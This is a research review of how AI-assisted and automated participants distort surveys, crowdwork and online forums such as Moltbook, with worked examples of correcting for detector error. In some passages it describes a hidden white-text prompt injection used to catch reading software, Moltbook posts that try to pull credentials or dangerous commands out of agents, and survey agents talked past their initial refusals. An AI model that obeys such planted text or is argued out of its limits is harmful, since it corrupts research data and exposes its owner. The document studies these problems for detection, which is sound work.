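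Robinson thinks that fully autonomous agents are still fairly rare and expects that to change as they get cheaper and more capable. Gordon told Retraction Watch that when he joined Prolific he could predict the next year of online sampling with some confidence, but that he would no longer feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. Anyone who relies on his April count for a study in December is therefore assuming that little has changed in between.

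## The view that automated counterparts belong in the measurement

Westwood and his critics disagree about how many automated respondents there are, but both sides want to keep them out of the data. Some researchers question that aim. Forums and social networks contain bots, and many of their users draft replies or check claims with a chatbot. An evaluator who removes all of this before measuring an AI's influence gets a result for conditions that don't occur on real platforms.

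### When AI help is normal behaviour

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, published in 2026 in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, closes by asking when researchers should treat AI mediation as "part of the ecological baseline of human responding", which is how people respond in ordinary settings with their usual tools. The answer depends on the "target cognitive system", meaning the thing whose thinking a study aims to describe. In a memory study, this is a person's own memory, so participants who look up the answers ruin the data. In a study of how people judge political claims at home, it may be a person together with a chatbot, and banning chatbots would make the study less realistic.

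The article raises this view only as a question and mostly treats AI mediation as contamination. But it also recommends sorting data collection by the role the evidence will play, which would let researchers ban AI for one purpose and allow it for another.

People unaffected by AI are also getting harder to find. Rilla and colleagues use the term "residual spillover" for the effects of earlier AI use on people who aren't using it now. They cite research in which brief use of a language model made people's ideas less varied and their later unaided work worse, and other research suggesting that people's speech has changed since ChatGPT appeared. A study that bans chatbots only stops participants from using them during the session, and participants may already have used them for years.

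This argument is much stronger for AI-assisted people than for automated accounts. Someone who checks an argument with a chatbot still forms a belief, while a fully automated account may have nobody behind it whose belief could change. The case for keeping automated accounts in a study therefore has to depend mainly on how they affect the people around them.

### Three effects of the same argument

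An evaluator might want to estimate any of three quantities. The unaided effect is the change that an AI's argument causes in people who read and respond without AI. The assisted effect is the change it causes in people who are free to use their usual AI tools. The total effect is the average change across all accounts now on a platform, including changes caused by accounts influencing one another.

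Suppose 1,000 accounts on a forum oppose a congestion charge. People run 800 of them and software runs the other 200. An AI posts an argument for the charge. For simplicity, assume nobody would have changed position without it. If the 800 people read the argument on their own, 96 of them change their minds, so the unaided effect is 12 percentage points.

Now suppose that half of these people habitually ask a chatbot whether an argument holds up. The chatbot mentions a cost that the AI left out, and only 4% of this half change their minds. That makes 16 people in this half and 48 in the other, and the assisted effect is 8 points. (It could also have been larger than the unaided effect, if the chatbot had endorsed the argument.)

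On the live forum, the automated accounts repost the argument, so people see it repeatedly and 80 of them change their minds instead of 64. In addition, 150 automated accounts post that they now support the charge. That makes 230 of the 1,000 accounts that have switched, a total effect of 23 points, which is nearly three times the assisted effect.

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A psychologist who studies reasoning wants the first, a consumer regulator probably wants the second, and a moderator worried about a campaign's effect on the forum may want the third. An evaluator can also leave the automated accounts on the forum and count only the people, which here gives 80 out of 800, or 10 points. This measure is often the most useful for judging risk to people, but the evaluator must know which accounts are human.

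### What machines do to the people around them

Deleting bots from a dataset doesn't show what an all-human platform would have looked like, because the bots have already affected the people who remain. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on markets, Wikipedia, Twitter and Reddit. Machines act differently from people, which changes the overall outcome even if nobody notices them. People also behave differently towards machines, and machines interact with one another.

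*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports an experiment that placed 221 students in nine online discussion threads over four days, some with only humans and others with AI agents as well. On a measure of how similar contributions were in meaning, the students scored 0.40 in the all-human threads and 0.30 or 0.31 in the threads with agents. Deleting every AI post from the mixed threads would not remove this difference, so a researcher who did so would overestimate how varied students' ideas are when they talk only to each other.

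The students' contributions became more diverse, although the agents' own writing gave little reason to expect this. The same team found that agents' comments in simulated discussions were much more alike than those of real Reddit users.

The share of students who received no reply also fell, from 63% to 27% with generic agents and 21% with agents given personas. Part of this drop is probably automatic, since the agents were there to reply. The 221 students also provide weaker evidence than 221 independent participants would, because students in the same thread influence one another and there were only nine threads.

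People's reactions also depend on what they believe about their counterparts. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which participants repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. The partner was a human or a bot, and participants were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots got more cooperation than humans did, but lost that advantage when participants were told their partner was a bot. An evaluator who promises participants that everyone in a study is human may therefore get different results from those on a platform where users can't be sure.

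Tsvetkova and colleagues call for field experiments in online communities that already have many bots. They also suggest that researchers might limit their own covert bots to these communities and make sure the bots do nothing unusual or harmful.

### Moltbook, where the people are the contamination

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Manifestos against humanity, posts about machine consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism soon made headlines as examples of what agents do among themselves. Researchers who want to study agents there have to consider that people may be posing as agents, the reverse of the usual problem of bots posing as people.

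*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register more agents with a simple program, or post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. The site had no way to check whether an agent was AI. Its database was so exposed that Wiz's researchers could edit other accounts' posts.

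Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate automated activity from human intervention by looking at when accounts posted. Many agents run on OpenClaw, a framework that wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to check the site and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who tells it to post will make the gaps between posts less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of these gaps by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours score about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 10, 2 and 26 hours score above 1.

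Li classed accounts with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and those with scores above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. The other 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify. None of the six viral themes that Li traced started with a clearly autonomous account.

A post can be "human-influenced" even if a model wrote every word, because the person may only have told the agent to write about a subject such as consciousness. Irregular timing may not show even that a person chose the subject, since an agent can also go off schedule when another account mentions it or its owner's laptop shuts down (Lewis 2026, *Autoreflection*). Lewis accepts that very regular posting can prove automation, and adds speed as another sign. One agent in that study posted 6,224 comments in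 eleven days, nearly a fifth of them less than a second after the previous one. Hardly anyone could have written that many comments, even in advance for a script to post.

Li had no accounts of known origin to test the method on, so the check relied on what happened after the security breach. Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li treats this as confirmation of the method because it suggests that human-influenced agents returned first. But regular posters surged over the next few days, and Li attributes this to automated agents resuming before human operators re-engaged. These explanations conflict, and if every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, neither type had an obvious reason to return first. Li also calls this a 44-hour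 shutdown, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. The 54.8% figure is reasonable evidence that people were heavily involved, but a poor estimate of how many accounts they controlled.

Other researchers accepted Moltbook's description of its members. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are "no human users in the interaction loop". De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in a version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* revised eight months after Wiz's report, describe the site as populated only by AI agents. They found that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. Human involvement might partly explain this similarity. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful. It acknowledges that some of the accounts it studied might be human and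 limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-like.

Software that recognises Moltbook posts doesn't solve the problem. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a classifier told them from Reddit posts with about 92% accuracy, but it learned to distinguish two websites, and the paper warns against treating it as a general AI detector.

For some questions, it doesn't matter who is posting. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, classed 18% of 228,684 Moltbook posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, although most of these were in a "manipulative" category that the company admits may be too broad. Some posts tried to get agents to reveal login credentials or run dangerous commands. The company argues that its findings hold whether people or agents posted the attacks. This is right if the aim is to measure what an agent on the site is exposed to, and for that purpose it makes sense to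 measure the platform as it is. The same data can't show how well AI agents persuade one another, because that depends on who wrote the posts and who responded.

### Problems with relying on the total effect

A total effect goes out of date when the mix of accounts changes, and the mix can change quickly. In Li's data, the share of active Moltbook accounts with autonomous timing was 9.2% around the end of January, 47.9% a few days later and 39.3% the following week. Even if Li's method misclassifies many accounts, an evaluator could not safely assume that a result from January still applied in February.

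The evaluator also cannot assume that the result will scale in proportion to the share of AI agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that a few agents helped people reach agreement, while an intermediate share made agreement less stable. A high share restored strong agreement, but on norms that came from the agents. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed participants in networks of 25 and had them choose and revise statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human or all-AI ones, though Gaubert and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

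This is a minor problem for a moderator who wants to know what a campaign is doing to a forum this week, but a serious one for a developer deciding whether to release a model that people will use for months. The unaided effect is probably the most stable of the three, because people's reasoning changes more slowly than the bots and chatbots around them.

A total effect also can't show whether the AI harmed any people. In the forum example, 80 people and 150 automated accounts switched sides. The total would have been the same with 30 people and all 200 automated accounts. If the argument was deceptive, the number of people it misled matters far more than the number of accounts that repeated it.

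Persuading an automated account can still harm someone if the account acts on a person's behalf. An agent that gives away its owner's login credentials may cause damage even though the owner never saw the message that prompted it. To count this harm, an evaluator has to find out what happened to the owner, because an evaluator can learn very little about it from the agent's change of position.

The same operator may also run both the AI that persuades and the accounts it persuades. At Moltbook's average of 88 agents per owner, two people could control all 150 automated accounts that switched sides in the example, and one of them could also be running the AI that posted the argument. That operator might be trying to make a product look persuasive, or just testing many agents at once.

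Li found that four Moltbook accounts posted about 32% of the comments collected in the site's first days, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person controlled all four, but concedes that their comments were more varied than usual, which is evidence against that conclusion.

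If one person controls many accounts, treating each as separate evidence makes a result look much more certain than it is, so the evaluator would have to group accounts by owner. Moltbook profiles displayed the owner's Twitter handle, which helps, but on many forums outsiders can't see who owns an account.

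## How many survey and crowdwork participants use AI or are AI

Published estimates of how many online participants use AI, or are AI, range from zero to more than 80%. Platforms differ a great deal, and researchers also count different things. Some count people who have ever asked a chatbot for help with a survey, some count single answers that a chatbot probably wrote, and others count whole surveys that software completed alone.

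Many researchers have only an impression of whether their participants use AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 44 had noticed participants using language models. Most of the 44 had noticed an AI-like writing style, and only five had used a detection tool.

### Recognising a chatbot's prose

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives one of the first estimates, made with a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell two kinds of writing apart. Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. The task is tedious for a person but trivial for a chatbot, so it was likely to produce a high estimate of AI use.

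General-purpose detectors did badly on these texts. GPTZero, a popular one, identified only six of ten summaries that the team had produced with ChatGPT. The team therefore trained a classifier for this task on 128 summaries that people wrote for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed, and 320 that ChatGPT wrote to the same instructions. It correctly classified 99% of the examples held back from training.

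The classifier labelled 21 of 46 new summaries (46%) as synthetic and rated 15 of them (33%) at least 98% likely to be synthetic. The often-quoted range of 33–46% therefore comes from using two cut-offs. The margin of error is wider, from 20% to 61%, because there were so few summaries. The team also logged keystrokes, which the classifier never saw. Workers had typed five of the summaries entirely by hand, and the classifier labelled all five as human, which is reassuring, though five is a very small sample.

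A few weeks later, a larger team repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 33–35% of the summaries were synthetic. Two of the co-authors, Gordon and Rothschild, now argue that the danger from automated respondents is overstated. That dispute about agents is separate from the question of whether people get help from chatbots.

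Both results describe the models of 2023 and are now out of date. A classifier trained on that year's ChatGPT might not recognise text from later models. Many survey answers are also too short to classify.

Even with longer answers, when a human reader and detection software disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. In *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2025) judged 49 survey answers to be AI-written, partly because people in different countries had told nearly the same story in the same order. A commercial detector rated 38 of these as 100% AI-generated and seven as 0%. The team stood by its judgement on the seven but had no independent record of who wrote them.

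### What participants admit

The simplest way to measure AI use is to ask participants about it. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants reported using language models to help them answer open-ended questions. The team surveyed about 800 Prolific users, and about two-thirds said they had never done this, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an article from Stanford's business school.

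The 34% is the share of people who had ever used AI this way, and it is a poor guide to how many answers in a given survey came from a chatbot. In Guntuku's data, for example, 68% of workers had used AI on a study at least once, but on only 1% of their submissions.

People are less open about using AI on a task they have just been paid for. In a second experiment on Prolific, with 720 workers, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro's team looked for near-certain signs of AI use, such as stray text from ChatGPT's web page in the pasted answer or an impossibly short completion time. Of the 31 workers who showed these signs, only 11 admitted using a language model. Another 31 people admitted it although the team's detectors had not flagged them, so self-reports and detection each identified users that the other missed.

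### Keystrokes and pasting

Logging what participants type and paste avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on a model's style or a participant's honesty. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed such logs for 928 Prolific participants in three studies between May and July 2025. A script flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared each flagged participant's keystrokes with the finished answer to see whether they could have typed it.

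About 9% of participants submitted text they apparently hadn't composed in the response box, even though the studies included measures to deter cheating. The paper describes this as consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding". These participants were also more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, which may mean some were completing studies for someone else.

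Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, provide the clearest comparison between platforms, because they ran the same survey of Americans about drones and privacy on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who both copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%).

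The study had no record of who had used AI, so it checked whether different signs of AI use agreed. On Mechanical Turk, 19 participants admitted using AI, and the pasting rules had already flagged 17 of them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rules flagged 39 of all 49 participants and so would have flagged about 15 of 19 participants picked at random.

The answers themselves are better evidence. One question was whom participants would like to have dinner with. In the four survey versions that allowed pasting, 16 of the 46 flagged participants chose a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with 1 of the other 153. That gap is hard to explain unless many of the flagged answers came from chatbots.

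The flagged participants were probably people. Only 67% of them answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, while every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. They probably had a chatbot do the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. The study of 928 participants had similar results. Those it flagged did better than others on the studies' tasks, by as much as 1.5 standard deviations, but answered questionnaire scales less consistently. For an evaluator who measures persuasion with a rating scale, a pasted answer may therefore be most useful as a warning that the participant's ratings are careless.

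The 84% comes from a small sample, and 20 of the 49 participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may account for much of the figure. Nobody can repeat the measurement, because Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026 and, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), shut it permanently on 30 September. The highest estimates in this literature therefore apply to a service that no longer exists. Some of its workers may have moved to other platforms, but the published counts for those platforms predate the closure and so would not include them.

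### Asking people not to use AI, and making it harder

The experiment with 720 Prolific workers also tested ways to reduce AI use. The team randomly assigned the workers to nine groups, which combined different requests with different obstacles. In the group with no request or obstacle, the classifier estimated that 27.6% of summaries were synthetic. The estimate was 15.9% for workers who were asked directly not to use language models and saw the abstract as an image that they couldn't copy.

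Asking people to do their best to summarise "in your own words" had little effect. The direct request worked better, but the summaries then kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, possibly because honest workers became nervous about reusing its phrases.

Xu and Malkin also tried a direct request, which they asked participants to agree to before starting. On Prolific, the share they flagged fell from 8% to zero, but in a group of 50 that is a drop from four people to none, which could easily be chance. Four in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%, and 0 in 50 with a rate of up to about 7%.

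On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting instead. They suspected at least 27.5% of that group of using AI, down from 84%, but the two figures are not comparable because blocking pasting removed the evidence that had exposed most of the earlier users. About 14% of participants sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting. Another 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about how companies should combine data. If workers who wanted to use a chatbot type nonsense instead, blocking pasting reduces the amount of AI text without making the data more useful.

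Rilla and colleagues had a more encouraging result on Prolific. In their pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted. In the main study, they blocked both actions and logged attempts, and only 4.7% of participants tried. They introduced several other checks at the same time, so we can't tell which measure caused the drop.

Asking for answers without AI can also stop some AI agents from completing a survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial browser agents through their surveys. Google's agent refused every time. Anthropic's completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but never completed it in 30 attempts when the first page asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's completions fell from 21 of 30 to 7 of 30. When the survey asked about AI use, the agents disclosed it in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed across all versions.

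This takes little effort and protects against someone who types "fill out the survey for me" and leaves, but it won't stop anyone who is prepared to argue. *We went looking for survey bots. Here's what we found* (Gasior, 2026) reports that some agents hesitated to take surveys for the market research company Conjointly, but carried on once staff told them they were helping to improve the company's defences.

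*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory, and found good data on some platforms but not others. It recommends recruiting widely for a first study, then limiting the main study to participants who provided good data in the first.

### From the share flagged to the true share

All detectors miss some AI and most flag some people, so the share flagged is not the prevalence. A detector flags AI cases at a rate equal to its sensitivity and human cases at its false-positive rate. If *p* is the prevalence, the total is

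flag rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate.

Solving this for *p* gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

If 100 of 1,000 participants are AI, a detector that catches 80% of AI cases and wrongly flags 5% of people will flag 80 AI cases and 45 people, or 12.5% of the sample. Correcting for both error rates gives the true share, (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 10%. A similar correction in the 2023 Prolific study raised its estimate only from 33.3% to 35.4%.

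With a poor detector, the correction can change the estimate substantially. Gordon tested several methods on the same five agents and on highly rated Prolific participants. The last column of the table gives the result of the first equation for a sample in which 5% of respondents are agents.

| Method | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flag rate if 5% are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's check for automated browsers | 100% | 0% | 5% |
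| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 9% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 11% |
| Three visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 33% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 15% |

Attention checks would flag 14% of a sample with no agents and 15% of a sample with 5% agents, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. No agent passed all three visual illusion tests, but 29% of the people also failed at least one. A researcher who counted every flagged participant as an agent would therefore report many agents in a sample made up entirely of people.

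Gasior used visual tasks of this sort in March 2026 to look for bots among 200 American respondents. People sometimes fail these tasks, so the analysis used Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability that each respondent was a bot, based on their results and an assumed overall share of bots. Assuming a 5% share produced 8 suspects and assuming 25% produced 16, so the count depended partly on the assumption. Several suspects had rushed through the survey, which is more typical of bored people than of agents. Gasior excludes them and puts the share of possible bots at no more than 2–3%, but the published breakdown leaves 4 to 10 people, or 2–5%. Conjointly's routine checks had already removed 109 other respondents, so this estimate applies to cleaned data.

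The formula also applies to Gordon's count of agents on ten platforms. Prolific's detector raised no false alarms on 124 people in its validation test. A reasonable upper limit on its false-positive rate is 2.4%, because at that rate a test of 124 people would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

On most platforms the detector flagged 1% of respondents or fewer. If its false-positive rate is 2.4%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which in practice means zero, so these results are compatible with there being no agents. For the Mechanical Turk sample with 16% flagged, the formula gives a prevalence of 16% if the false-positive rate is zero, and (16 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or about 14%, if it is 2.4%.

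The detector's false-positive rate is probably below 1%, because a detector that wrongly flagged 2.4% of people would have flagged roughly that share on every platform, and it flagged fewer on the others. That would put the Mechanical Turk figure between 15% and 16%, if honest workers there were no more likely to set off the detector than people elsewhere. They may have been more likely to if some of them worked through remote servers, as many suspect workers did in 2018.

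The failure rates of 6% to 41% that Zhang and colleagues found need more correction. They measured a false-positive rate of 2.4% by testing people in person, and it matches the upper limit for Prolific's detector only by coincidence. If the tests catch every agent, as they did when agents worked alone, prevalence is about 4% to 40%. If they catch only 67%, as they did when a person helped the agent, it is about 6% to 60%. False positives could make up a good part of the failures at the low end, while the estimate at the high end depends mostly on how many agents the tests miss.

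### Agents that nobody tested

These calculations assume we know the detector's sensitivity, but we don't know it for real agents. Prolific's detector caught all 125 automated surveys in its test, which came from repeated runs of the same five agents. This shows that it reliably recognises those five, but not whether it would catch agents that work differently.

Five agents are too few to show that a detector would catch most others. Even if the five had been drawn at random from all agents in use, a detector that recognised only 55% of agent types would catch all five about 5% of the time. The draw wasn't random, since four of the five were well-known commercial products, and someone who makes money from fake responses has good reason to build or buy something else. The expert-built agent in the study by Zhang and colleagues passed every test it tried to pass, which shows that an agent can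 be built to pass such tests.

If the detector flags 1% of a sample with no false alarms, the true prevalence is 2% when half the agents are of a type it never catches, and 10% when nine in ten are. No amount of data from the detector can distinguish these cases. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* makes the related criticism that nobody independent has validated the platforms' defences against opponents trying to beat them.

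The "under 1%" figure therefore covers only detectable agents. This doesn't make a high number of hidden agents likely, but the argument that there are few has to rest on the cost of building them and the difficulty of keeping their accounts.

### Why the two counts don't add up to one

There is strong evidence that participants use AI to help with their answers. Classifiers, typing logs, admissions and donated chat histories all point to the practice, despite having different weaknesses. On Prolific in 2025, roughly a tenth or less of participants pasted in outside text in studies with written answers. Gordon's study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found people using language models to improve their answers, especially on open-ended or difficult questions, at rates similar to those in earlier work.

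Nobody has comparable evidence of language-model agents completing surveys on their own. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of such agents in the summer of 2025, and the respondents that Gordon's team flagged on Mechanical Turk behaved like older scripted bots.

The main study by Rilla and colleagues comes closest, but its results are hard to interpret. They hid an instruction in white text on a white page, telling any software that read it to use the word "hazelnut". Sixteen participants, or 1.6%, used the word. These may have been full agents, or people who had a browser assistant read the page and suggest an answer. Google's reCAPTCHA gave 2.7% of participants a suspiciously low score, but these included only 2 of the 16 "hazelnut" participants. If both checks were good at detecting the same agents, they should have flagged far more of the same participants.

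The figures for assistance and automation can't be added to get the total share of contaminated responses, because the samples came from different years and the two detectors can catch the same respondent. Perplexity's agent, for example, enters its text by pasting, so it would set off both a pasting rule and a check for automated browsers. On Mechanical Turk, adding the 84% whom Xu and Malkin flagged to the 16% whom Gordon's team flagged would imply that nobody answered unaided. An evaluator who needs a total has to run both detectors on the same participants and count each participant once.

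## How much public online discussion is written by AI

A survey panel has a list of participants, and researchers can check them with typing logs or browser tests. An open forum has no such list, an account may need only an e-mail address, and outside researchers usually see only the public posts. Published figures on how automated forums are also measure three different things: accounts run by software, texts that a language model wrote or edited, and requests that software sends to websites.

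The most alarming figure is for web requests, but it has little to do with influence. Fortune (2026) reported that bots made 61.9% of the requests that Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, counted in late August 2026. A bot here is any program that fetches a page, such as a search engine's crawler. A crawler that copies a whole forum overnight may send more requests than all of the forum's members, but it doesn't post, vote or have opinions that others could change.

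### Automated accounts

The best-known estimate of automated accounts is nearly ten years old. In 2017, Varol and colleagues put bots at 9–15% of Twitter users, a figure that *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) still cites. Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its daily users, a number Elon Musk disputed in 2022 while trying to get out of buying the company. Both estimates could have been right, because Twitter would not have counted an openly automated account that posts earthquake alerts as false or spam, even though it is a bot by Varol's definition.

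*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, also applies the old figure beyond the accounts originally measured, giving 9–15% as the share of bots among social media accounts in general.

Much of this research relied on Botometer, a tool from Indiana University that scores Twitter accounts from 0 to 1 on features such as timing, contacts and language. Researchers choose the score above which they call an account a bot, and their choices have ranged from 0.25 to 0.76, according to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of fake news on Twitter. Critics also found that Botometer mistakes people for bots, which inflates the count most where bots are rare. The French study kept the 11 users Botometer flagged, citing doubts about the result. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories on X, still treats the tool as well validated.

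*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) examines bots that other Reddit users had recognised. Users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to an automated comment, and two websites collect these votes. The study covers the 3,389 accounts with at least ten votes. The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began falling in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced it would charge for automated access.

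This decline should not reassure an evaluator much, because the method mostly finds helpful bots that have been active for a while. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that malicious bots may delete their accounts before they collect ten votes, and an account that passes for a person would collect none. The bots that users recognise are also the easiest to exclude. For example, Reddit's own moderation bot, AutoModerator, has posted more than 600 million comments, all under its own name.

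### AI-written text on Reddit

Text detectors can look for automation that other users have missed, if the text is long enough. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38.1 million comments posted in 51 large Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 for *Machines in the Crowd?*. They excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens (a little under 200 words), which left 9.0 million. They therefore did not estimate how many of the other three quarters were written by AI.

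The team counted a comment as machine-written only if its detector, Fast-DetectGPT, gave a probability of at least 99%. The highest monthly shares were 8.46% in r/teenagers, 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience. Communities devoted to discussion, including r/ChangeMyView, had the lowest shares, none above the 1.28% that r/politics reached in September 2023.

La Cava and colleagues call their estimates very conservative, and lowering the threshold to 95% doubled them. But the strict threshold didn't remove every false positive. The detector flagged r/teenagers comments written before ChatGPT existed. The team found that these comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and attributed them to earlier text-generating tools. It seems at least as likely that teenagers were pasting the same phrase over and over, which a detector that looks for predictable text could easily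 misclassify as machine-written. The r/teenagers figure, the highest in the study, may therefore be one of the least reliable.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) uses more recent data to compare 26 communities where people ask for practical information, such as r/legaladvice, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts rose by 2–3 percentage points more in the information communities. Comments showed no such difference. The study included texts as short as 200 characters, or two to three sentences, so it covers much shorter texts than La Cava and colleagues did.

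Ibrahim and Zaki compare the change in average detector scores between the two groups rather than labeling individual posts, so any bias that stays constant over time cancels out. But if AI-written comments had risen by ten points in both kinds of community, the study would have found no difference between them. An evaluator therefore can't use the result to estimate how much of Reddit is AI-written.

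They also found that Fast-DetectGPT could not reliably separate machine-written comments from human ones, so they added another detector. La Cava and colleagues relied on Fast-DetectGPT alone. The comments they analyzed were much longer, which helps detection, but the finding is still a reason for caution about their figures.

### LinkedIn, X and political forums

Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, has estimated how much AI text people see as they browse. It asked users of its browser extension to share the results for posts they scrolled past, and analysed about a million posts from the spring of 2026. The Decoder published the share that Pangram judged to be fully AI-generated:

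| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Pangram didn't analyse posts under 50 words. On most platforms, longer posts were more likely to be AI-written, so the 41% figure for LinkedIn would be a poor guide to its short posts and comments. On Reddit, 98% of replies were human-written.

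The people in this sample had installed an AI detector and agreed to share their data. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*) that the figures are probably a lower bound, because such people are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. But people may also install a detector because they see an unusual amount of AI text, which would push the figures up. Spero said the company estimates the detector's false-positive rate at about one in 10,000.

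An academic study of LinkedIn shows how much false positives can matter. For *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million posts from June 2025 to February 2026 and scored the 995,629 with at least 50 words. They used a free model that Pangram had helped develop, which sorts texts into four classes from human-written to AI-generated. It classified 23.16% of the posts as AI-generated, but it also classified 6.56% of posts from before ChatGPT that way, and those were almost certainly written by people.

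If the false-positive rate is still 6.56% and the model detects every AI-generated post, the correction used earlier for survey panels gives a true share of about 18%. The share would be higher if the model misses some. The model is much less useful for counting posts that people wrote and then polished with AI. It classified only 41.9% of the old posts as human-written and put more than half in the two middle classes, although hardly any of their authors could have used a chatbot.

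*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) labels the 30% of comments whose detector scores look least human as "LLM-assisted". This may be good enough for comparing writing styles, but it can't show how common LLM-assisted comments are, because the same rule would label 30% of comments in any year, even before language models existed.

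Short posts are also hard to classify. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) applied Pangram's commercial detector to campaign material. It had to exclude texts under 70 tokens, and it notes that the detector works best above 100 words. A one-sentence reply on a political forum would usually be shorter than both.

### One web page in four

The broadest estimates cover the whole public web. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 through the same free model that Wu and colleagues used. The model flagged 10% of them as AI-written. It flagged more than a third of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10–15% of all pages carry a date.

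Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) arrived at a much higher total in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive, Common Crawl, and estimated that 22.9–24.4% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Unlike Pew, they corrected for detector error, using pages from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors flag human writing as AI, and texts of known origin to estimate how often they miss AI writing.

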